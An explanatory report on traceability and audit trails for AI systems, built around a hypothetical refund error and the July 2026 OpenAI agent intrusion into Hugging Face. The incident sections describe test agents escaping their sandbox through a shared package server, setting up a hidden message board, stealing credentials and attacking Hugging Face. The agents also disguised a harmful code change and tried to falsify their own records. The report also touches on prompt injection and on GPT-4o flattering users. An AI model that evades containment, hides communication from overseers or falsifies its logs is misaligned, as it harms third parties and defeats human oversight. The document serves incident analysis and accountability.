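# Traceability and demonstrable process as security properties of AI systems

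## What are traceability and demonstrable process, and why count them as security properties?

A system is traceable if its records let someone follow an outcome back to the actions, inputs, components and people that produced it. The process of building and changing a system is demonstrable if it leaves evidence that outsiders can check without having to trust the builder. The US Defense Department was already asking computer makers for versions of both in 1985. They have become more pressing because companies now let AI models issue payments, edit code and send email, and because a model's behaviour depends on training and settings that the people affected by it never see.

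A log is a time-ordered list of events that a computer system writes as they happen. An audit trail combines logs with other records, such as signed approvals, that an organisation keeps so that someone else can later check who did what, when and with what authority. Provenance is the recorded origin and history of a dataset, a model or a piece of software. People turn to these records after an incident, which is an event in which an AI system causes harm or crosses a boundary that people had set for it, or in which someone attacks or misuses it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, was one such incident. Reconstruction means working out from the records what happened, in what order, and what caused it. The evidence is often split between the developer that builds a system and the deployer that puts it to use, since these may be different organisations.

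### What the usual goals leave out

Introductions to computer security usually name three goals. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read information, integrity means that only the right people and programs can change it, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. A company could meet all three and still be unable to tell which request led to a payment or who is responsible for it. This could happen even if the clerk's account had permission to send the payment, the database stored it correctly and nothing was down, because none of the three goals requires the company to be able to trace a payment to a request or a responsible person.

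Integrity and availability protect a log once it exists, as they protect any other information, but a separate requirement is needed to make someone keep a log and record the right things in it. An empty log has perfect integrity, and so does a log of the wrong things.

### Accountability in the security texts

The Department of Defense (1985) made that demand in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. The criteria were a scale for grading commercial computer systems by how far the military could trust them with classified data. One basic requirement was that a system identify each user. Another was that it keep and protect audit information so that investigators could trace actions affecting security to the responsible party. From class C2, two steps up from the bottom of the scale, every audit entry had to give the date and time, the user, the type of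 event and whether it succeeded. The Department also wanted enough detail to link each event to the person who acted, or to the person they acted for.

Its other concern was assurance, which included requiring a demonstrable process for making the system, though not by that name. Manufacturers had to design, develop and maintain a trusted system under formal controls, test it during development, and have it re-evaluated after any change that might weaken its protections. These controls were required because the protections are themselves hardware and software, so anyone who can alter them undetected can bypass every other requirement. The basis for trusting them also had to be documented clearly enough for someone independent to judge the evidence.

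Butler Lampson's *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004) lists accountability as a separate need alongside the usual three security goals, and defines it as knowing who has had access to information or resources. In Lampson's model, a guard stands between each request and the resource. The guard establishes who is making the request (authentication), decides whether they are allowed to make it (authorisation) and records it in an audit log, so that people can later work out what happened and why. Lampson calls authentication, authorisation and auditing the gold standard of security because each word begins with Au, the chemical symbol for gold.

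Lampson's account of delegation is perhaps even more useful for AI. A program often acts on someone else's authority, or "speaks for" them, as he puts it. In his example, Alice, an Intel employee, opens a web page at Microsoft. A temporary key on her computer speaks for the key on her smart card, which speaks for Alice, who belongs to a project group with permission to read and write the page. Every link in this chain needs evidence, and Lampson wanted systems to record the reasons for each access decision so that an auditor could check them later. An AI model that handles a customer's request through a retailer's account adds links to the same kind of chain.

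Newer standards keep the idea. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes a design principle from NIST, the US standards institute, that it must be possible to trace security-relevant actions to the entity behind them. The paper also cites the software engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which defines traceability as the degree to which people can establish relationships between such things as requirements, system elements and tests. The paper objects that these linked records don't establish whether a given change was justified. For example, a ticket number on a code change shows that the two are related, but not whether the change was a good idea.

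Security standards also use the term non-repudiation, which means roughly that someone who took an action cannot credibly deny it afterwards. The usual tools are cryptographic. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if any part of the data changes. A digital signature is a code, made with a secret key, that shows who vouched for a piece of data and that nobody has changed it since. As Lampson explained, anyone who knows the matching public key can verify it. An attestation is a signed statement that someone carried out a given step on given inputs with a given result. These tools make records tamper-evident, which means a reader can detect a later alteration even if nothing prevented it. Detecting a missing entry takes more, such as chaining the hashes together. Non-repudiation is narrower than traceability because it can tie a manager to an approval without showing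 what the approval led to.

French practice lists traceability alongside the usual security goals, though the wording varies. The Ministère de la Justice's *Guide d’homologation de la sécurité numérique des systèmes d’information* (2025) lists a system's security requirements as availability, integrity, confidentiality and *traçabilité*. Tenacy (2022), a security software vendor, describes a rating scheme called DICP in which the fourth criterion is proof, and attributes the method to ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, though a vendor's page is weak evidence of what the agency recommends. Traceability and proof are also not quite synonyms, since an investigator can follow a trail that would not convince a court.

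### Records of operation and records of making

The Orange Book had separate requirements for tracing what users did and for controlling how the manufacturer built the system. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Joshua Kroll used "traceability" to cover both. He argued that it requires establishing how a system worked, how it was created and for what purpose, in a way that explains why the system behaves as it does. On this account, records are valuable because they connect the mechanical operation of the system to the human decisions behind it, and so to the aims of whoever governs it. Kroll drew his requirements from AI principles and policy documents around the world, matched them with the available technologies, and found gaps between what traceability requires and the tools practitioners have.

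Other papers set about as wide a scope. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) treats an automated decision as part of a process that runs from the system's conception through its use and consequences to any investigation. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends traceability to development, testing, operation and users' behaviour.

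Two kinds of record follow from this. Records of operation show what requests the system received, what data it read and what actions it took. Records of making show how people built, changed and approved the system, and include training data provenance, test results, change history and sign-offs. The distinction matters because different people tend to hold each kind, and an organisation can be good at keeping one and very bad at keeping the other.

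French government systems provide an example of records of making. Under the procedure in ANSSI's *L'homologation de sécurité en neuf étapes simples* (2014), staff assemble a file on the system's boundaries, its risks, and the gap between the security objectives and what they find. A senior official then signs a formal decision that accepts the remaining risks and allows the system into service. The agency strongly prefers a single signatory because it considers the responsibility personal. Someone with questions two years later can read what information the official had and which risks they accepted.

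### A test that a system can fail

An organisation can log a great deal without making its systems traceable. Treating traceability as a property requires a test that a system can fail. A simple test is whether a named outsider can answer a stated question from the records within a stated time.

The test comes fairly clearly from the Department of Defense, which wanted a competent person to be able to evaluate accountability information "within a reasonable amount of time, and without undue difficulty". *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), which specifies what an AI provider must record for later investigation, frames its requirements so that an auditor can check them using only the record, without access to the system. The test calls for an outsider because a system's own engineers can fill gaps in the record from memory, and it sets a deadline because an answer that takes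 three months may come too late to limit the damage.

The Orange Book says that a system is secure only with respect to some specific policy. Similarly, a system is traceable only with respect to some question, and stating that question keeps the term from becoming too broad. For example, in most systems it is easy to find out which account sent a payment, but in nearly all of them it is hard to find out whether the payment would have gone out under last month's settings.

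The test's weakness is that it covers only the questions someone thought to ask in advance. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) proposes that an accountable system should record the state of the world at each decision point, the options it considered, the one it took and the results it observed. The paper concedes that "relevant" and "sufficiently complete" are complex notions whose meaning may change over time, and that there may be no provably correct choice. Organisations will have to choose which questions to cover, and some incidents will raise questions they didn't choose.

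Traceability and demonstrable process count as security properties, rather than quality-management ones, mainly because they have to hold while someone is working against them. An intruder may delete the log, an employee may make a change under a shared account, and a company facing a lawsuit may have a motive to destroy records. Records that suffice only when everyone is honest would fail in these cases, which matter most. The Department of Defense anticipated some of this. It required a C2 system to protect its audit trail from modification and unauthorised destruction, and it required testers to look for obvious flaws that would let an unauthorised person reach the audit trail.

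### The wrong refund

In a hypothetical case, a retailer deploys an agent to handle returns. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. The retailer's agent can look up orders and send refunds of up to €500. A customer returns one €45 kettle, and the agent refunds €450.

No confidential data leaked, the service stayed up, and the agent had permission to send the sum. A log with the C2 fields would correctly record the time, the returns agent's account name, the event type "refund" and the result "success". But it would not help the retailer's insurer, whose investigator wants to know within two working days why the agent paid ten times too much and who is responsible.

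The investigator begins with the transcript, the record of one agent run: its instructions, inputs, reasoning, tool calls and their results. The reasoning, called the chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it acts or answers. Here it mentions a refund of €450, which is a lead, though written reasoning does not by itself establish what caused the action. The tool calls are more informative. The agent queried the order system for the amount due, and the system returned 450. So the customer did not trick the agent with a cleverly worded message, and the agent did not misread a number.

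The agent looks blameless and the error inexplicable if the investigator reads only the records of operation. The records of making show that on Tuesday an employee changed the order lookup to return the total for the customer's whole order of ten kettles instead of the price of the returned item. A manager approved the change, and the file contains no test of the refund function after that. The investigator has an answer within the two days, and the retailer's system passes on this question.

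Small changes to the story would make tracing fail. If the employee had used a shared administrator account, the trail would end at the account. If the model's developer held the transcripts and took three weeks to release them, the answer would arrive late. Fragmentation is a subtler failure, in which every record survives in some database but nothing links the records to the same refund. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for records that connect the user's request, retrieved data, intermediate reasoning, tool calls, validation results, human approval and final action in one recoverable chain.

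The retailer would need more than its current records if the insurer asked whether the faulty lookup really caused the overpayment, or whether the agent would have paid €450 anyway. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* grades records from L0 to L3. At L1, an auditor can recover the steps behind a decision and put them in order, which most monitoring software already allows, according to the paper. At L2, someone can rerun a single step with a different action while keeping the randomness in the rest of the run unchanged. This is a form of replay, which generally means running a model again on recorded inputs to see whether it does the same thing. According to the paper, an auditor can determine which component caused an outcome only from L2 up. L3 adds what an attribution needs to withstand a hostile challenge, including a statement of its own uncertainty. The retailer's records reach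 only L1, so the investigator's finding about Tuesday's change is only a very good inference.

### Whether records prevent anything

The obvious objection to calling traceability a security property is that records describe harm and do not stop it. The retailer has overpaid by €405 however good its records are. The Ministère de la Justice concedes something similar in the guide to its own approval procedure, where it warns that approval does not protect a system from digital risks. According to the guide, approval informs the people who decide what to do about those risks, and the work leading up to approval brings them under control.

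Lampson thought real-world security depended more on police than on locks. His defensive strategies include keeping attackers out and confining them, but also recovering from damage and punishing those who caused it. He argued that an attacker weighs the value of the gain against the severity of the punishment multiplied by its probability, and records raise that probability. If a customer could trick the agent out of €405, and the penalty would cost her the equivalent of €2,000, the fraud stops being worth it once the retailer has roughly a one-in-five chance of catching her. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) summarises a similar argument about privacy by Weitzner and colleagues, who proposed making data leaks easy to trace so that the existing legal system can punish the people responsible.

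Deterrence has limits because network attackers are hard to find, let alone punish, as Lampson admitted in the abstract of the journal version. A fine also does not deter a language model, so deterrence for AI agents has to work on the people and companies around them: the user who might plant an instruction, the employee who skips a test, and the company that deploys the agent.

The argument from containment and repair seems stronger because it does not depend on anyone fearing punishment. MIT's course notes *Architecting a secure system* present auditing as a way to limit damage, because computers will often allow requests they should have refused. Lampson points out that attackers can repeat an undetected attack, and that the victims do not know they have anything to recover from. The same is true of accidents. Once the investigator has traced the overpayment to Tuesday's change, the retailer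 can reverse the change, list every refund since Tuesday and correct the wrong ones. Without the records, the retailer could not explain the overpayment, and the agent would keep making more of them.

Some harm cannot be repaired. Lampson said explicitly that recovery does not help with secrecy, because nobody can make a leaked file unread again. He also treated national security as a separate case, where prevention matters more because the stakes are higher and no police or courts can punish attackers. An AI system capable of damage on that scale would need strong preventive controls however good its records were. Accountability also requires more than records, whatever the scale of the damage. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) lists identifiable actors, a body that can question them, and the possibility of consequences, with records in support. If the insurer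 cannot refuse the claim and nobody at the retailer has to explain the missing test, a perfect audit trail may change very little.

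## What did it take to reconstruct the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

In the refund case, the insurer's investigator had one agent, one transcript and one changed lookup to examine. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, and the two companies that held the evidence did not at first know they were looking at the same event. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a small outside team each reconstructed the attack from different records, and six weeks passed before all three accounts were public.

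According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI was running an internal test called ExploitGym, which measures whether an agent can exploit a given software flaw. It had switched off some of the safeguards that normally block hacking to see what its models could do without them. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept it off the internet and away from other agents. But the agents shared one service, a store of software packages called Artifactory. They found flaws in it and used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. They came across Hugging Face users' login credentials on public web pages, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems.

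The outside team had two members from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents that used the improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale.

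### The warnings at OpenAI

Agents had been using Artifactory as a message board since 12 May, when one posted a request for a file missing from its task. Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents accessing the internet against the rules. OpenAI does not mention any action that followed.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which something inside the research network was trying many network entry points in turn. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped, so it continued. By then, agents had held administrator rights over Artifactory for about a day, but OpenAI did not discover this until the following week.

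The agents overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July and the service went down. On 5 July another alert went off, and this time responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised code and changed settings. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a replacement online on 6 July. It resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the afternoon of 8 July the agents had a new message board.

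The replacement server started with an empty cache, so agents could no longer reach the old messages. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is built from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, lists the deletion of the messages among the company's responses to the outage. This fits with OpenAI's statement that it preserved the old storage, since the deletion affected the live service and not the stored evidence.

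The fourth warning came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A monitoring tool flagged unusual requests from Artifactory's accounts to the system that controls identities and permissions. Agents were breaking further into OpenAI's own infrastructure at the time, and nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later.

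OpenAI had a fair amount of information before the attack, but the people who needed it did not have all of it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know on 5 and 6 July that the message board existed, or why agents talking to each other mattered. Yet responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen it in May. This looks like the fragmentation that can stop an investigator from tracing a single refund, but here it affected people deciding whether to restart a test. Someone who had read all three findings together on 6 July would have known that agents kept finding ways out of the sandbox and were sharing what they found.

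Agents are supposed to hack things in ExploitGym, so a port sweep during a run could look like expected behavior. OpenAI still concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. OpenAI's account of the warnings is the only one. The outside team's remit excluded events before 26 June and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, so no independent party has checked who knew what in May and June.

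### How two investigations became one

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using software in which a language model sorts security signals from everyday noise. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in and that the company did not know which model powered them. OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected.

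The link between OpenAI's agents and the attack emerged on 20 July. While investigating the previous day's alert, OpenAI found that its agents had been storing files in an account at an outside storage service, using a leaked credential belonging to one of the service's users. The files included credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could rotate (cancel and replace) them, and Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them while responding to the attack.

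On its own, this match was suggestive, because more than one thief can hold the same stolen credential. OpenAI says only that the match raised the possibility of a single incident. The case became much stronger with two further matches, because Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

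For about a week, each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face could see what the attacker had done on its servers but had no transcripts, while OpenAI had the transcripts but did not know to search them for Hugging Face. The server address might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI sooner, though it isn't clear when anyone there noticed it or recognised whose it was. The connection depended on one company warning another about leaked credentials, which is a sensible practice but a rather unreliable way to identify an attacker.

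### What Hugging Face could see from outside

By 16 July Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried to analyse them with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the material was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. It ran the model on its own machines, so this analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the log to an outside provider. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, which is plausible, although nobody has published a comparison.

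The company released a fuller timeline on 27 July. Willison (2026) called it extremely detailed in a short post of the same title, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. According to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the timeline covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July.

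Hugging Face reconstructed most of the attack using some of the agents' own logs. The agents had taken over a machine that a cloud company's customer was renting, and used it as their base for the attack. Hugging Face retrieved the logs from that machine while it was working to stop the intrusion. It worked out which commands the agents had run and matched them with its own platform logs. The agents had encrypted much of what they sent, and GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of it.

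Matching the agents' log against Hugging Face's server records guards against forgery, because anyone who controls a machine may be able to alter its logs. If the agents' log shows a request being sent at a certain moment and the server recorded it arriving, a forger would have had to change both records. The reconstruction is weaker where only one record exists. It also covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover, and Hugging Face cannot tell from its side how many it missed.

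The daily totals allow a rough check on whether the records are complete. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) lists 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th, so about 44% fell on 11 July. Wijk and colleagues, working from records on OpenAI's side, found that messages between the agents also peaked that day. Two separately collected sets of records would be unlikely to agree on this if either had lost a large part of the attack.

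Hugging Face still could not observe the attacker's internal workings. In its summary, the company refers throughout to "the agent", in the singular, and infers what the agent was after. Only OpenAI could provide information on how many agents there were, how they divided the work and what they wrote in their reasoning.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July that limited the scope of the investigation and let OpenAI redact non-public information. The three investigators were to have two days at OpenAI's offices and to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what happened and in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the nature of the test contributed.

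This is close to a real-life version of the traceability test set out earlier, with named outsiders, stated questions and a stated time. The records did not pass on the first attempt. After the two days, the investigators reported that they could not draw confident conclusions, mainly because they did not know how OpenAI had put together the data or how much was missing. They went back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August, making six days in total, and published on 26 August.

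The investigators had two main sources. The first was a copy of the message board, which OpenAI had made on 20 July. Agents had posted messages by creating folders in Artifactory whose names contained the text, so the record existed only because the software happened to keep the names. The copy contained about 20 million files and folders, of which 1.2 million had names beginning with the two letters that agents used to mark a message. Most of these were fragments of files that agents had split up to send. Joining the fragments gave the investigators roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, or a little over 70,000 items including those they could not classify.

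The other source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A person could not read even one of those in six days, so the team gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The team used about $400,000 worth of API credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models), which OpenAI supplied free. OpenAI also raised the team's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Safety filters blocked the team's analysis, as they had blocked Hugging Face's, but OpenAI could turn the filters off.

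The AI analysts searched all the transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or helping other agents. For each stretch of text, they listed the relevant entries and rated each one's importance from 1 to 5. Other AI analysts then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up their findings for the humans to check. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how the company had assembled the data.

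#### Choosing the transcripts

For the first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the flaws the agents had used. These transcripts were a poor basis for describing what the agents did as a group, because a search for known signs finds the parts of an attack that the searcher already understands. It can miss an agent that recruited others or planned the work without using any of the search terms.

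To measure the problem, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the 285 transcripts for the agents who wrote them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then checked about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced 25% of them. The true share was probably a little higher, because the search missed some agents whose transcripts were in the set. Even so, most of the agents' activity was outside the 285 transcripts.

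For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's location and the agents' two-letter mark. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. The broader set added detail and also corrected earlier assumptions. For example, the investigators had assumed that the word "PHASEONE" in many messages referred to a stage of a joint project. They could now see that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others.

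#### Rebuilding the clock

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no timestamps for individual actions, which an ordinary log would have included. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not restore them with the time and computing power available. Without these timestamps, nobody could put the actions of 1,200 agents in order or tell which agent had copied an idea from which.

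The team used the moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date or receiving a dated reply from a website. (Often the agent could see the time only because it had internet access that it should not have had.) They then spaced the entries between two such moments evenly. If an agent saw that it was 14:00 at entry 200 and 15:00 at entry 320, the method would put entry 260 at 14:30.

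These estimates can be wrong because actions do not all take the same time. If entry 201 in this example had been a program that ran for 40 minutes, entry 260 would really have happened at about 14:50. The team tested the method by hiding some of the known times and estimating them from neighbouring ones, and OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions as a further check. Wijk and colleagues report that the estimates were quite accurate in most cases, though they know of some faults and expect others. One event was dated before the message board existed, which they attribute to a transcript in the wrong order, a badly wrong estimate or a misreading of the event.

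The result agrees closely with OpenAI's table of events. The two accounts place the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 and at 09:41 on 10 July, the first leak of internal data from Hugging Face at about 04:40 and at 04:38 on 11 July, and the first command that an agent ran on a Hugging Face server at about 16:00 and at 16:07 that afternoon. The agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, because the outside team took some technical details of the intrusion from the companies' timelines. The accounts differ on how many credentials the agent found on 10 July. The outside team reports two, and OpenAI reports 14.

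#### Measuring what was missing

The team repeated the check on 100 random messages, using the larger set. This time an AI analyst had to find the exact action that had written each message, and it succeeded for 93. For another six, it found the agent that had probably written the message, or had written a program that did, but could not find the action. In some of these cases the transcript broke off before the message appeared, and in others a restart of the agent's environment had wiped the relevant part.

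From this the investigators concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board, but only a bit over 90% of the activity itself. This fits with a separate estimate that 3 to 4% of the time was lost to restarts. Because the sample is small, finding 93 out of 100 is compatible with a true figure anywhere between about 86% and 97%.

More importantly, the check measures only coverage of the message board. OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for the board, and the investigators tested them against messages from the board. Both steps would have missed an agent that attacked Hugging Face without visiting the board. The investigators looked for other channels and found a few, including files that agents passed through outside services, but judged that these carried a small minority of the communication. A stronger test would take a random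 sample of the 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's reconstruction and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts.

### What the records could not supply

Most of the transcripts have small gaps, and the turning point of the incident is only partly explained. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a great many agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators think an outside process shut them down, but they do not know what it was, although some system presumably logged the shutdown.

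The AI analysts also introduced errors. One omitted a large amount of data from an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, but only three to six were genuine, and in none of them did the agent alert anyone.

Errors of judgement are harder to catch than errors of fact. In one case an agent used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking label. The AI analyst that summarised the episode failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made too much of it, since the agent had obtained approval from the other agents on the message board. Wijk and colleagues worry that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of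 whichever agent it was reading about. They also could not rule out that it misled them on purpose, since the same model had taken part in the attack. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and three people had time to spot-check only a small part.

I would not conclude that the team should have done without them, because nobody could have read this much material by hand in six days.

Findings that a person can check against a message or an action, such as who posted which credential and when, deserve more confidence than the analysts' summaries of what agents were trying to do.

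The investigators also could not run the main model. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it, restricted access to it, and told the team that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. This made sense as containment, but it prevented the investigators from putting the model back into a similar situation to see what it would do. OpenAI has kept the model in storage, so such a test may be possible later.

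Finally, some agents tried to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts show small-scale traces of this. The traces Wijk and colleagues found were obvious tests, and they saw no sign that falsified entries had distorted the main story, but they accept that they could have missed more skilful attempts. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to compare because OpenAI does not specify whether its graders and monitors read the same transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received.

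### Which records answered which question

Reconstructing the attack required more than one set of records, and the most useful evidence often came from sources that nobody had designed as audit trails.

| Question | Answer | Records behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacked Hugging Face? | OpenAI's agents | Credentials in the outside storage account, which matched those that Hugging Face had rotated; the server address and storage account in Hugging Face's evidence |
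| What customer content did they reach? | Five datasets that appear to be connected with cybersecurity tests | Hugging Face's platform logs and the agents' logs from the rented machine |
| How many agents took part, and did they cooperate? | About 700, which shared tools and divided up the work | The message board and the transcripts |
| In what order did things happen? | Known to within minutes for the main events | OpenAI's table of events, Hugging Face's timeline and the rebuilt transcript times |
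| What did OpenAI know beforehand? | Three warnings before the attack | OpenAI's alerts and its responders' findings, which no outsider has checked |

The agents' purpose is less settled. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI describes the attack similarly. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the chains of thought that the agents mainly wanted information about the program that would score them. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, the AI analysts tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When the analysts had to choose one main motive per agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%.

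The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they admit that the two motives are often difficult to separate. An agent that downloads a record of someone else's attempt might want the solution, or might want to see how the attempt was scored. Hugging Face's logs would look the same in both cases. But one strong piece of evidence for the outside team's reading is that the agents worked out the expected answers within hours of setting up the message board and did not use them. They held back because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer not obtained in the intended way.

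As far as the investigators could establish, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The agents could have submitted the answers they already had on 9 July and received full marks. The investigators could not have learned this from any transcript or platform log, because it depended on how OpenAI had set up the test.

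## How does an AI audit trail differ from ordinary IT logs?

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack used server logs to see what the agents did and transcripts to see what they were trying to do. An organisation that follows standard logging guidance would have the server logs but might not have the transcripts, because the guidance predates such agents.

### What an ordinary log holds

NIST's latest finalized guidance on IT logs is still Kent and Souppaya's *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (2006). It covers logs from three sources. Security software such as firewalls and antivirus programs records blocked connections and suspected attacks. Operating systems record logins, file accesses and changes to accounts. Applications record requests and responses. For example, a mail server can log the sender, recipients, subject and attachment names of every message, and a business application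 can log which financial records each user opened.

Organisations first used logs mainly to find faults, but now also use them to investigate attacks, catch fraud and show that they follow the rules. An investigator usually starts with the most detailed log and checks it against others. For example, if an intrusion detection system has recorded malicious commands from an outside address, the investigator may find other traffic from that address in the firewall log.

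In one example from the guide, a web server logged a request for a statistics page with a string of commands attached. The decoded commands told the server to download a file called "nikons" from another machine, make it executable and run it. Anyone who knows the command language can work out from this single entry what the attacker wanted.

A draft replacement, Scarfone and Souppaya's *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023), advises organisations to decide what each log is for and warns that recording more is not necessarily better. It also asks reviewers whether it should cover new technologies such as generative AI. According to NIST's project page *Log Management* (2021), last updated in November 2025, the institute was still working through comments on the draft.

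### No code to look up

When an ordinary program does something odd, an engineer can use the log entry to look for the responsible lines in that version's source code. A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers set during training, and its context, all the text it is processing at that moment. Nobody can yet read the weights the way an engineer reads code, so an investigator depends heavily on a record of the context.

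*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling an agent to "find and fix the bug in the authentication module". The agent might read files, compile code and run tests, but inspecting its software beforehand can't show which of these it will do, and it may act differently the next time.

The cause of an action can therefore be a sentence in a document. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The "nikons" request was also hostile text, but the server processed it by fixed rules, so an expert could predict its effect. A hidden sentence may work on one model and fail on another, so the investigator needs to see both the sentence and what the agent did after reading it.

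The record also has to include the text as the model received it, which may differ from what a tool produced. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it never sees all the error messages. The fault would lie in the scaffolding, the code that connects a model to its tools. An investigator with only the tool's log would probably conclude that the agent had ignored the errors.

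### Whose account, and on whose behalf

Investigators' usual starting assumption, that the account in an access log was used by its owner, is a poor one for agents. An agent may work through the account of the person who started it, or through a service account that it shares with other agents, as OpenAI's agents did with Artifactory's accounts.

Lampson's idea that one party "speaks for" another helps identify what ordinary IT logs are missing. An AI audit trail has to show who made the request, which agent acted, which account it used, and what permission it had. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, the trail must also show what permission it passed on.

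Suppose a finance manager lets an agent pay invoices of up to €1,000 until the end of June. On 3 July the agent asks a second agent to pay a €900 invoice. The bank's log shows the manager's account, a valid login and a sum under the limit, so the payment looks fine. An investigator would need the original permission, with its end date, to see that neither agent had the authority to pay.

Existing advice covers parts of this. Ezell and colleagues want developers to record how an agent got into each tool: whether it needed credentials, whether the user or the developer supplied them, or whether the agent created its own account. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, a government body, publishes a logging checklist for AI systems that includes the user's account, role and login method, and any new service accounts or wider permissions. Neither explains how to record a chain of agents,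 which seems a serious gap because one agent in the July attack assigned work to hundreds of others.

### Changes without a release

An investigator can usually use a version number to identify the code an ordinary program was running. Settings also affect the program's behaviour, and many applications log major changes to them. But an AI system has more parts that can change its behaviour while the product keeps the same name and version. The developer can update the model or edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. A tool's owner can also change its description, which the model relies on to use the tool.

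Ezell and colleagues collect several cases. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI traced this to a modified system prompt. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had updated GPT-4o and found that the model now flattered its users. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. A business that had logged only the name "GPT-4o" would have had to guess from the date which version wrote a given answer.

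### One task, several systems

A single request may pass through a retailer's app, a model provider, a search service and another company's agent. Each keeps its own log, with its own identifiers and clock. Large websites have a similar problem, but one company often controls most of the logs.

A task can be hard to follow even on a single project. Zheng and colleagues monitored six coding agents working on the same software and still had 3,153 events after merging related ones. Some of the agents delayed each other by locking files that others needed. Any one agent's record would probably have shown only unexplained retries.

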